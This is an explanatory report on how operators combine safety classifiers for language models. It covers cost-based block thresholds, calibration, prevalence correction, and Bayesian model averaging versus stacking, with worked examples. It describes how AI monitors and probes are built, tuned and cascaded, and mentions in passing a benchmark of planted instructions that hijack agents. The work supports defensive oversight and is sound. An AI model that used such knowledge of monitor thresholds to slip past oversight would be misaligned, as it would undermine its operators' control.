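# Combining safety classifiers by decision cost or by predictive fit

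## The block-or-allow decision: scores, error costs and the threshold

Companies that run large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, use classifiers to detect harm. One classifier may read what the user typed, another the reply, and a third the command that an agent is about to execute. Each produces its own estimate, but the system must either block a given input or allow it. Combining safety classifiers means turning their estimates into that one decision, which includes deciding how much weight to give each classifier. One approach weights classifiers by how well they have predicted the right labels, and another by the cost of their mistakes.

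### The monitors, and why a system runs several

A monitor is any classifier that scores a request, a response or an action for harm, however it works. A guard model is a language model given this one job. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, it reads content and decides whether it is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Anyone can download guard models such as Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Commercial services such as OpenAI's Moderation API do similar work. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes such services as computing a risk score and comparing it with a preset limit, whereas a general language model prompted to act as judge may return only "accept" or "reject". A rule filter is cruder still and only checks whether the content contains a fixed pattern, such as a known piece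 of malicious code.

A probe is a small model that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors, which are the numbers that model computes while producing text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost, whereas a probe adds only the cost of running it because the activations already exist. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with guard models.

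One reason to run several monitors is to save compute. A monitor that needs little compute can screen everything and pass the doubtful cases to one that needs more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's own training and evaluation runs, where activation classifiers run at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and escalate to automated investigators that need more compute. The other reason is that monitors miss different things. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe screens all traffic, and a combination of probe and language-model classifier evaluates whatever the first stage flags. Anthropic's tests had shown that the probe and the language-model classifier each detect things the other cannot.

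Adding monitors also creates more ways to inconvenience users. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited how far the company could deploy it.

### Scores and errors

A monitor outputs a score, which is read as the probability that the input is harmful. A score of 0.2 on a request to scan a network for open ports means a 20% chance that the request is harmful. The system blocks any input whose score reaches a threshold. Its errors are false blocks, such as stopping a nurse who asks about the fatal dose of a painkiller, and misses, such as letting through a request for working ransomware. How often either error can occur depends on prevalence, the share of inputs that are harmful. If one request in a thousand is an attack, prevalence is 0.1%.

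A score can safely be read as a probability only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that a fifth of the inputs it scores at 0.2 are harmful. A monitor can separate harmful from benign inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving all of a calibrated monitor's scores keeps every pair of inputs in the same order, so ranking measures don't change, but a score of 0.05 now corresponds to a real probability of 0.1. In the tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their stated confidence was less reliable than that of the lesser-known LLaDA-Guard. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) warns that an overconfident guard may pass harmful content as safe with high confidence, while an underconfident one may block benign content unnecessarily.

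Log loss measures how good a monitor's probabilities are, case by case. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the true label. If a monitor scores a harmful request at 0.9, the loss is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. One harmful request scored at 0.01 therefore adds more to the total loss than 40 scored at 0.9. Log loss does not account for the consequences of a mistake.

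### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a false block costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. An input has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so blocking costs (1 − p) × F on average. Allowing it goes wrong with probability p and costs p × M on average. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

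The right-hand side is the threshold. When the two sides are equal, either choice will do. The derivation is standard, and the usual machine learning reference is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

If a miss is as bad as a false block, the threshold is 0.5 and the system picks the more probable label. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/6 (about 0.167), and if it is nineteen times as bad, to 1/20 (0.05). At that last threshold, an operator is right to block a request with an estimated 94% chance of being innocent, because the 6% chance that it is harmful exceeds 5%. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

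The decision depends on the two costs only through their ratio, M/F, so doubling both changes nothing. The operator therefore doesn't have to put a dollar price on a leaked exploit. It only has to decide how many false blocks it would accept to prevent one miss, which is still hard but easier than setting a price.

The formula depends on calibration. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the result as a theorem about calibrated models: when costs are scaled so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, the best threshold is c. With the halved scores described above, an operator who sets the threshold at 0.05 is blocking at a real probability of 0.1, and so behaves as if a miss cost nine times as much as a false block instead of nineteen times. The operator can correct this by rescaling the scores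 or, equivalently, by moving the threshold.

It also assumes one F and one M for all inputs, although helping someone grow a pathogen is a worse miss than helping someone write a phishing email. The cost of a false block, F, also depends on what happens to a blocked query. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries on the ground that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocked queries went to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of being refused. This makes F smaller, which justifies a lower threshold. The company describes blocking a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign, as a low threshold would do. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic attributes the reduction to the classifier's improved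 ability to separate benign from dual-use questions. Better scores can therefore reduce false blocks even when F and M stay the same.

### What happens when harm is rare

If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a set of 100,000 contains 100 harmful requests and 99,900 benign ones. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful requests and falsely blocks 1% of the benign ones would block 90 harmful requests and 999 benign ones. Only about 8% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

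Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost ratio. If a miss is as bad as five false blocks, the monitor prevents 450 units of harm but causes 999 units of annoyance, and the operator would do better to switch it off than to run it at this setting. If a miss is as bad as nineteen false blocks, the monitor prevents 1,710 units of harm and is worth running. The break-even ratio is about 11.

The threshold F / (F + M) does not include prevalence because a calibrated score already reflects how common harm is in the traffic. A monitor calibrated on one mix of inputs is therefore miscalibrated on another. Test collections tend to have a far higher share of harmful inputs than live traffic presumably does. In the XSTest benchmark, 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. In ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts to a public chatbot, roughly 7% are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis.

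Elkan gives the correction for cases where the base rate changes but harmful and benign inputs each look as they did before. Suppose a monitor trained on data in which half the examples were harmful gives a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%. A score of 0.99 corrects to 9%. To reach a threshold of 0.05 after correction, the raw score has to be about 0.98. An operator who applied the 0.05 threshold to raw scores would block far too many harmless requests.

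### Budgets that name no costs

Many operators fix a maximum false-block rate and catch as much harm as they can within it, without ever writing down F or M. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that at most 1% or 5% of benign validation sessions trigger a flag, because one false flag can interrupt a whole session of innocent work. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, treats a cap on the false-block rate as one of two ways to pose the problem. The other is to declare benefits and costs and maximise the difference.

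A budget still implies a cost ratio. Loosening the threshold slightly catches a few more harmful inputs and falsely blocks some more benign ones. If the operator chose the right threshold, this gain and loss balance, so M/F equals the number of extra benign inputs blocked for each extra harmful input caught. Medical statistics has a geometric version of this condition, based on the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. *Automated Assessment of Cardiovascular Sufficiency Using Non-Invasive Physiological Data* explains that the lowest-cost threshold is the point where the curve touches a line whose slope is (benign inputs / harmful inputs) × (F/M).

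The implied ratios can be surprisingly large. On a separate test of single cybersecurity requests, moving the probe of Alfano and colleagues from its 1% setting to its 5% setting raised the share of harmful requests caught from 67.6% to 78.7%, and the share of benign requests flagged from 2.0% to 5.7%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the looser setting would add about 336 false blocks for each additional harmful request caught. This figure is rough because it rests on about 28 extra flags among 750 benign requests. Choosing the looser setting for such traffic means treating a miss as at least that many times worse than a false block. That may be right for serious cyberattacks, but the "5%" label doesn't make the judgment apparent.

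Weights on error rates also need converting to a per-request basis. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for their probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false blocks of ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false blocks of benign security questions that resemble attacks. The weight on ordinary false blocks is ten times the weight on misses because attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a percentage point of the false-block rate covers 999 times as many requests as a percentage point of the miss rate, so the weights treat one miss as about as bad as 100 ordinary false blocks. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which made a miss about as bad as 20 false blocks, but the team changed it because it produced more misses than they were willing to accept. For the probe design they favoured, the change roughly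 halved misses on short attacks, from 16.7% to 8.6%, and raised false blocks on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The team set the weights by looking at the error rates and deciding which were tolerable, and most operators probably do the same.

A rule for setting the threshold implies a cost ratio even if it doesn't mention costs. Youden's index, common in medicine, picks the threshold that maximises the sum of the catch rate and the rate of correctly cleared cases. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that the ratio this implies depends on prevalence. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, the index treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false block, and at ToxicChat's 7% prevalence, about 13 times as bad. A fixed false-block rate has the same defect. If attacks become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, including anyone's view of the costs, the implied M/F rises tenfold.

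A false-alarm rate can be measured per check or per task. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% per task when an agent's task involves ten independent checks. The actual rate can also differ from the one an operator sets. In Gao's experiments on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions meant to hijack them, thresholds intended for 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on test data.

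### From one score to several

When a system combines scores from two monitors instead of using a single score, its decision also depends on how it weights them. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the monitors give the same request scores of 0.02 and 0.12. With equal weights, the average is 0.07 and the system blocks the request. If the first monitor gets four-fifths of the weight, the average is 0.04 and the system allows the request, even though the monitors and the error costs are the same.

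Bayesian model averaging, the standard statistical method, weights each monitor's influence on the final decision by how well that monitor predicted past labels. This report calls these fit weights. Decision weights are instead chosen to minimize the total cost of false blocks and misses. They need some justification, because the threshold already accounts for the error costs F and M, and choosing weights by cost uses them a second time.

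## How Bayesian model averaging weights monitors by predictive fit

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) assumes that exactly one of the monitors gives the true probability of harm for every input, and that the operator doesn't know which. A monitor's weight is the probability, given the labelled data, that it is the right one. The weights don't depend on the costs of false blocks and misses.

### From labels to weights

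Suppose an operator has K finished monitors and a validation set of n inputs that people have labelled harmful or benign. The calculation has four steps.

1. Each monitor gets a prior weight, which is the probability the operator gives it before seeing any labels. An operator with no favourite uses 1/K for each.
2. The operator computes the likelihood of the labels under each monitor. For a harmful input this is the monitor's score, and for a benign input it is one minus the score. The likelihood of the whole set is the product of these n numbers.
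3. The operator multiplies each monitor's prior weight by its likelihood and divides by the sum over all monitors, so that the results add up to 1. These are the posterior weights.
4. For a new input, the combined score is the average of the monitors' scores, with the posterior weights.

Suppose a validation set has two requests, one harmful and one benign. Monitor A scores them 0.8 and 0.1, so its likelihood is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Monitor B scores them 0.6 and 0.3, so its likelihood is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With equal priors, A gets 0.72/1.14, or 63% of the weight, and B gets 37%. If A scores a new request 0.02 and B scores it 0.12, the combined score is 0.057.

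Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) give the general formula in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. In it, each model also has unknown parameters, and the likelihood is an average over a prior distribution for them. Because of that averaging, making an already vague prior ten times vaguer can cut a model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten, even though it barely changes the model's predictions. Finished monitors have no parameters left to estimate, so an operator who only wants to weight them avoids this well-known problem.

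The logarithm of the likelihood is minus the monitor's total log loss on the validation set, so

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × exp(−total log loss).

The odds between two monitors change only with the difference in their total log loss, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A lead of one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and a lead of 5 nats multiplies them by e⁵, about 150. If two monitors start with equal weight and there are no others, the one that trails by 5 nats keeps less than 1% of the weight.

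A monitor can easily gain a lead of 5 nats, either through a small difference in average log loss or on a single input. If A's average log loss is 0.01 lower than B's, a difference few people would consider important, A leads by 5 nats after 500 inputs and by 50 nats after 5,000. If A gives a harmful request a score of 0.5 and B gives it 0.001, that one request multiplies the odds in A's favour by 500. A monitor that scores a harmful request at exactly 0 permanently loses all its weight, so a judge model that returns only "accept" or "reject" needs its outputs converted to probabilities before BMA can use them. BMA also treats every label as separate evidence, so 300 rewordings of one jailbreak count 300 times.

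### Why the costs can stay out of the weights

If one monitor is right, there is a strong argument for BMA. If the right monitor gives the input a score of s, the expected cost is (1 − s) × F for blocking and s × M for allowing. The operator doesn't know which monitor is right, so it averages these costs across the monitors using the weights. Both costs are linear in s, so the result depends only on the weighted average of the scores. The operator should block when this average exceeds F / (F + M), the same threshold as for a single calibrated monitor.

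In the earlier example, A scores the request 0.02 and B scores it 0.12. With four-fifths of the weight on A, the average is 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the system allows the request. If a false block counts as one unit and a miss as nineteen, the expected cost is 19 × 0.04 = 0.76 for allowing and 0.96 for blocking. The threshold already accounts for the higher cost of a miss, so that cost is not a reason to give B more weight. With equal weights, the system would block this request, at an expected cost of 0.96 instead of 0.76.

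Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, states that BMA is optimal on average over the prior when one of the models is true and the prior is correct. Under those conditions, an operator who adjusts the weights for cost can only do worse.

A monitor can be calibrated without being right in this sense. Suppose a monitor that reads only prompts gives a group of requests a score of 0.2, and a fifth of them are harmful. A monitor that also reads the replies might find that 40% of the group have an even chance of being harmful and that the rest are harmless. The prompt monitor is calibrated, but its score is wrong for every request in the group. An operator who runs two monitors because each detects things the other cannot, as Anthropic does, has already rejected BMA's assumption.

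### When no monitor is right

Statisticians distinguish three settings. In the closed setting, the true model is on the list of candidates. In the complete setting, a true model exists but is not on the list, perhaps because it is too unwieldy to use. In the open setting, nobody can write the true model down. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, define "open" more narrowly, as covering only problems where nobody can even conceive of a true model.

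If an operator's experts could judge any request correctly but cannot read every request, the setting is roughly complete. If experts disagree about what counts as harm, or attackers keep inventing new kinds of request, the setting is open. Most safety monitoring is probably closer to open than to closed.

To see what BMA does outside the closed setting, one needs a measure of how far a monitor is from the truth. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is such a measure. For an input whose true probability of harm is p and whose score is s, it is

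p × ln(p/s) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)),

and a monitor's overall divergence is the average of this over inputs. It equals the monitor's expected log loss minus the expected log loss of the true probabilities. A monitor that is right on every input has a divergence of zero.

As the number of labels n grows, the monitor with the smallest divergence has a lower total log loss than every other monitor, by a margin that grows in proportion to n. Its weight therefore goes to 1 and all other weights go to 0, even if it is a poor model and the next-best monitor is almost as good.

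Suppose 10% of requests of a certain kind are harmful, and monitor A always scores them 0.05 while monitor B always scores them 0.20. The divergence from the true rate is 0.021 for A and 0.037 for B. Over 10,000 such requests, A's expected lead in log likelihood is about 160 nats, so B's weight is practically zero and the combined score is 0.05. (With 1,000 requests, B still comes out ahead by chance about one time in seven.) Giving A two-thirds of the weight and B one-third would produce the correct score of 0.10. An operator who considers a miss fifteen times as bad as a false block blocks requests that score above 0.0625, and would therefore wrongly allow all of these requests under BMA.

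The weight can also collapse onto one model before the data justify it. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, summarise earlier studies in which one model received nearly all the weight although several predicted about equally well. In those studies, a fresh sample from the same source could shift the weight to a different model.

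### Selection instead of combination

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem when they used BMA to build ensembles. In *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, Domingos applied BMA to sets of classification rules and compared it with partitioning and bagging, which are more ad hoc. Bagging trains copies of a classifier on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. BMA's error rates were consistently higher than those of the other two methods, even though it was supposed to be theoretically optimal. Domingos concluded that BMA has a marked tendency to overfit.

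Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the results were unsurprising and that the only flaw was the belief that BMA combines models. Minka calls BMA "soft model selection" because it spreads its weight over several models only while there are too few data to tell them apart. In Minka's reading, Domingos (1997) had already shown that real combination works because a combination can express patterns that no single member can.

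Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the target class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle serves as a classifier, and an equal vote among the three is always right. The arrangement is not quite symmetric, so the topmost circle fits slightly better than the other two. BMA therefore shifts its weight onto that circle and becomes less accurate as the training set grows. According to Minka, BMA would eventually shift its weight onto the better of two classifiers even if their error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

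For example, suppose three monitors each look for a different warning sign, and a request is harmful if at least two signs are present. BMA would gradually reduce the weights of two of the monitors toward zero.

Minka proposes keeping Bayesian inference but changing the hypotheses. The operator puts a prior on weighted combinations of monitors and infers which combination produced the labels, rather than which single monitor did. On the circle problem, this converges to the equal vote. I think most statisticians would now accept Minka's diagnosis, but it does not make BMA suitable for an operator who wants an ensemble.

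### Grünwald and Langford's theorem

When the list of monitors is short, BMA finds the one with the lowest expected log loss, given enough data. Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that with an infinite list, BMA can fail to find the best classifier however much data it gets.

Their classifiers give only yes-or-no answers. To apply Bayes' rule, they assign each classifier an unknown error rate that is the same for all inputs, so a classifier with an error rate of 0.2 gives its own answer a probability of 0.8. When they asked three Bayesian researchers how to handle such classifiers, all three proposed this conversion. The theorem also needs the following assumptions:

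- The list of classifiers is infinite, and the prior falls off slowly along it, at roughly 1/k for the k-th classifier.
- The prior on the error rate does not rule out any value below 0.5. For the result about the full weighted average, it must also exclude values of 0.5 and above.
- The converted model is wrong, in that no classifier with a constant error rate gives the true probabilities.

If the best classifier errs on 20% of inputs, a system that picks the single most probable classifier can have an error rate of almost 36%. For BMA itself, which uses the full weighted average, the error rate can provably reach almost 25.9%. Grünwald and Langford suspect that BMA can do as badly as the single pick, but they haven't proved it.

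The construction for the single pick uses one good classifier, which errs at random on 20% of inputs, and infinitely many guessers. Each guesser guesses on 70% of inputs and is right on the rest, so it errs on 35%. Some guessers will be right on all n validation inputs by luck. The first of these appears after about 2^(0.7n) classifiers on the list, so its prior is about 2^(−0.7n), but its likelihood is close to 1. The good classifier has a much higher prior, but its mistakes reduce its likelihood to about 2^(−0.72n). For large n, the lucky guesser therefore has the higher posterior and is picked, and it errs on 35% of new inputs. Collecting more labels rules out that guesser, but another one further down the list is then picked instead.

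Averaging over many guessers would cancel their independent mistakes, so the proof for BMA itself uses a different arrangement. All the classifiers, including the good one, guess on 40% of inputs. The bad ones also make identical mistakes on about a tenth of the remaining inputs, and averaging cannot remove these shared mistakes.

An operator with a handful of monitors can ignore this theorem. It requires classifiers with infinite VC dimension, meaning that they can label some arbitrarily large sets of inputs in every possible way. For a finite list of N classifiers, Grünwald and Langford's analysis implies poor performance only when there are fewer than log₂ N labelled inputs. That threshold is three inputs for eight monitors and about ten for a thousand. The theorem may be more relevant to training a monitor, which involves searching an enormous space of candidates, than to weighting finished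 ones.

For a short list of yes-or-no classifiers converted in this way, BMA puts its weight on the one with the fewest errors. This is not guaranteed for graded scores, where a monitor with a lower log loss can have a higher decision cost at a particular threshold.

### Stacking on log loss

Stacking also sets weights by predictive fit, but it scores the combination instead of each monitor separately. Let q be the probability that a monitor gave to an input's true label. Stacking on log loss picks the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that minimise

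−Σ ln(w₁q₁ + … + w_K q_K),

where the sum runs over the validation inputs. BMA multiplies each monitor's probabilities over the whole validation set and compares the products. Stacking averages the monitors' probabilities on each input first.

BMA and stacking give different results when monitors have different strengths. Suppose that on 60 of 100 inputs, A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, and that on the other 40 these probabilities are reversed. A's total log loss is 54.5 and B's is 76.5. Because of this 22-nat difference, BMA weights A about 3.5 billion times as heavily as B. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, which reduces the total log loss to 49.1, lower than A's alone.

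Reichelt and colleagues explain that a model's BMA weight is the probability that it generated all the data, while its stacking weight estimates the probability that a new data point comes from it. Yao adds that when the models' predictions differ sharply, a model's stacking weight is roughly the share of cases on which it predicts best. A monitor that is poor overall but best on requests in Swahili, for example, can therefore keep some stacking weight. Yao also describes a hierarchical version of stacking, in which the weights vary with the type of input and those for types with little data are estimated partly from the other types' data.

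Stacking also has a Bayesian justification. Le and Clarke proved that, in the complete setting, the stacking weights minimise the posterior expected loss as the amount of data grows. Yao shows that, in the closed setting, stacking on log loss under the model's own probabilities gives the same weights as BMA. The two methods therefore give different weights only when the list of monitors is inadequate.

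Yao and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation. The data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models had the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none matched the true distribution. The model with mean 3 is nearest, and its expected log-likelihood is higher than that of the model with mean 4 by 0.1 nats per observation, or 5 nats after 50 observations. BMA concentrated its weight on the model with mean 3. Stacking kept a mixture of models and, averaged over 500 repetitions, predicted new data better than BMA at all but the smallest sample sizes.

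They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the model with mean 4. Each copy had its own share of the prior, so BMA shifted weight towards the copies and made worse predictions. Stacking was unaffected apart from numerical noise. An operator who runs several lightly modified versions of one guard model could have the same problem with BMA, unless the operator divides one prior weight among the versions.

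More evenly spread weights do not always improve predictions, though. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical models for each of three hazards (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires) to predict the annual losses of US counties. They fitted the usable candidates to 20 counties and tested the combinations on 10 others.

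| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out log score, BMA | Held-out log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, and the differences are negligible. Ten counties per task is a small test. The method also uses approximate log losses and a penalty that pulls the stacking weights towards the BMA weights. Still, on the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the model that BMA weighted most heavily, and the two methods predicted about equally well. Very different weights can produce nearly the same performance if the models are similar or similarly flawed.

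Stacking avoids the collapse, but it still minimises log loss rather than the number or cost of errors. An example from Grünwald and Langford shows how much this can matter with only three classifiers. Half of all inputs are harmful. On each input, one classifier, chosen at random, gives the right answer, and the other two both follow the same coin flip. Each classifier is therefore wrong a third of the time, and a calibrated version would give each input a 2/3 or 1/3 probability of being harmful.

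By symmetry, stacking gives the three equal weights. This lowers the average log loss from 0.64 for a single classifier to 0.61. But whenever the coin flip comes out wrong, the two mistaken classifiers outvote the correct one. If misses and false blocks are equally bad, so that the threshold is 0.5, the stacked combination is wrong half the time. BMA would do better here by putting all its weight on any one of the three, which is wrong only a third of the time.

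## How a better-fitting monitor can make costlier decisions

BMA and stacking both judge monitors by log loss, which contains neither F nor M. Log loss is still a kind of decision cost, because it equals a weighted sum of what a monitor's block-or-allow decisions would cost at every possible threshold. A deployed system uses only one threshold, so the monitor with the lower log loss can still make costlier decisions there.

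### Log loss as decision cost added up over thresholds

Let c be the threshold F / (F + M), with costs scaled so that F + M = 1. A false block then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. At a threshold of 0.05, for example, a false block costs 0.05 and a miss costs 0.95, the ratio of 1 to 19 used earlier.

Take a harmful request with a score of s. At every threshold up to s, the system blocks it and pays nothing. At every threshold above s, the system misses it and pays 1 − c. If threshold c gets the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), these costs add up to

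∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₛ¹ dc/c = −ln s,

which is the log loss for that request. For a benign request, the errors happen at the thresholds up to s, where the system blocks it and pays c:

∫₀ˢ c / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫₀ˢ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − s).

This is again the log loss. Let R(c) be the total cost of a monitor's decisions on a set of requests when the operator applies threshold c to its scores. Adding up the requests gives

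total log loss = ∫₀¹ R(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc.

The identity holds for any monitor, calibrated or not.

The Brier score, another common measure of fit, is the squared difference between the score and the label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. It comes out of the same calculation if every threshold gets a weight of 2. A harmful request then contributes 2∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)², and a benign one contributes s². (Flores and colleagues state this theorem without the factor of 2, which changes no ranking.)

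Log loss gives much more weight to extreme thresholds. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 21 at 0.05 and about 1,000 at 0.001. On the scale of cost ratios, log loss weights equal proportional changes equally, so the range in which a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false block counts as much as the range from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. The Brier score puts only 5% of its weight on thresholds below 0.05. Both measures are symmetric around 0.5, so they weight thresholds above 0.5, where a false block is worse than a miss, as heavily as those below it. Few safety operators would ever use a threshold above 0.5.

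The identity comes from educational testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted to grade students on the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, so that only honest probabilities would maximise a student's expected grade. Scoring methods with this property are now called proper scoring rules, and they include log loss and the Brier score. For questions with two possible answers, Shuford and colleagues found a way to generate a practically unlimited number of such rules.

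In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described these rules in terms of convex functions, which curve upwards. The function's second derivative gives the weight on each threshold. The function t² gives the Brier score, with a weight of 2 at every threshold, and t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives log loss, with a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected the integral to choices between two options, each with its own cost ratio. Later work has mostly generalised or refined the result. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended it from yes-or-no events to forecasts of averages and quantiles. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, built many other measures using the cost at a single threshold as the basic unit. Pruss (2026) gave a version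 that needs no derivatives or continuity assumptions.

### What the weights on thresholds mean

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) explains why anyone would want such an average. Suppose you have a probability for rain but don't yet know which decisions will depend on it. You may have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive, or accept a bet, and each decision has its own threshold. The expected cost of acting on your probability is then an average over thresholds, each weighted by the chance of facing a decision with that threshold multiplied by its expected stakes. Under mild conditions, every such average is a proper scoring rule, and the right rule for you depends on the decisions you expect to face.

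By this reasoning, log loss suits someone who doesn't know the threshold. A company that sells one guard model to banks, schools and hospitals might be in that position. An operator with a single gate and a settled cost ratio knows the threshold, so it should put all the weight there and judge a monitor by R(c) at that threshold.

Levinstein also doubts that log loss is exactly right for many people. A homeowner should care whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because that affects how much insurance is worth buying. Whether it is one in a million or one in ten million makes no practical difference, but log loss still distinguishes between them. Similarly, a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 misses a harmful request whether it scores the request 0.01 or 0.0001, but the lower score adds 4.6 nats more to the log loss.

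### A worked example

Suppose an operator has labelled 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and has two monitors. Monitor A flags few requests, most of which are harmful. Monitor B flags ten times as many and catches most of the harmful requests. Both monitors are calibrated, and each gives only two different scores.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with the high score | 60, scored 0.9 | 600, scored 0.15 |
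| Harmful among them | 54 | 90 |
| Benign among them | 6 | 510 |
| Score of all other requests | 0.0046 | 0.0011 |
| Harmful among the others | 46 | 10 |
| Total log loss | 312.7 | 332.1 |
| Total Brier score | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Cost if a miss is as bad as 19 false blocks | 880 | 700 |

A fits the labels better than the other monitor by 19.4 nats. With equal priors, BMA therefore gives A about 270 million times as much weight, so the combined score is practically the same as A's.

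If a miss is as bad as 19 false blocks, the threshold is 0.05, and each monitor blocks the requests it gives its high score. A causes 6 false blocks and 46 misses, for a cost of 6 + 46 × 19 = 880. B causes 510 false blocks and 10 misses, for a cost of 510 + 10 × 19 = 700. Blocking nothing would cost 1,900, so both monitors are worth running, but the one BMA selects costs about a quarter more than the other.

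Compared with A, B catches 36 more harmful requests but blocks 504 more benign ones, or 14 for each extra catch. An operator willing to block up to 19 benign requests for each extra catch should choose B. Both monitors are already calibrated, so recalibrating them would not help.

The identity makes it possible to find out where A's lead in log loss comes from. Between two neighbouring scores, neither monitor changes any decision, so the integral splits into a few simple pieces:

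| Threshold | False blocks that equal one miss | Cheaper monitor | Its lead in log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0011 | More than 939 | Neither (both block everything) | 0 |
| 0.0011 to 0.0046 | 215 to 939 | B | 18.9 |
| 0.0046 to 0.067 | 14 to 215 | B | 63.6 |
| 0.067 to 0.15 | 5.7 to 14 | A | 17.9 |
| 0.15 to 0.5 | 1 to 5.7 | A | 61.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.11 to 1 | A | 22.1 |
| Above 0.9 | Less than 0.11 | Neither (both block nothing) | 0 |

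B is cheaper whenever a miss is between 14 and 939 times as bad as a false block, and it gains about 82 nats over this range. A gains about 102 nats at higher thresholds, but 22 of these come from thresholds above 0.5, where a false block is worse than a miss. Those 22 nats are more than A's overall lead, so B would be ahead by 2.7 nats if only thresholds up to 0.5 counted.

The operator would not have discovered the problem by checking other popular measures. A has a much better Brier score than B. It also has higher accuracy, the share of requests on the correct side of a 0.5 threshold, because it makes 52 errors there, while B, which blocks nothing at that threshold, makes 100. A survey by Flores and colleagues of 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences. Accuracy measures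 the decision cost for an operator who considers both kinds of error equally bad.

### Reversals in real data

The example is invented, but forecasters have found the same effect. Flores and colleagues compared four models that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer. Doctors may recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen if the risk is above a threshold, which different guidelines set at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%, had the worst log loss, at 0.193 per patient against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. But averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its decision cost was about a fifth lower than theirs.

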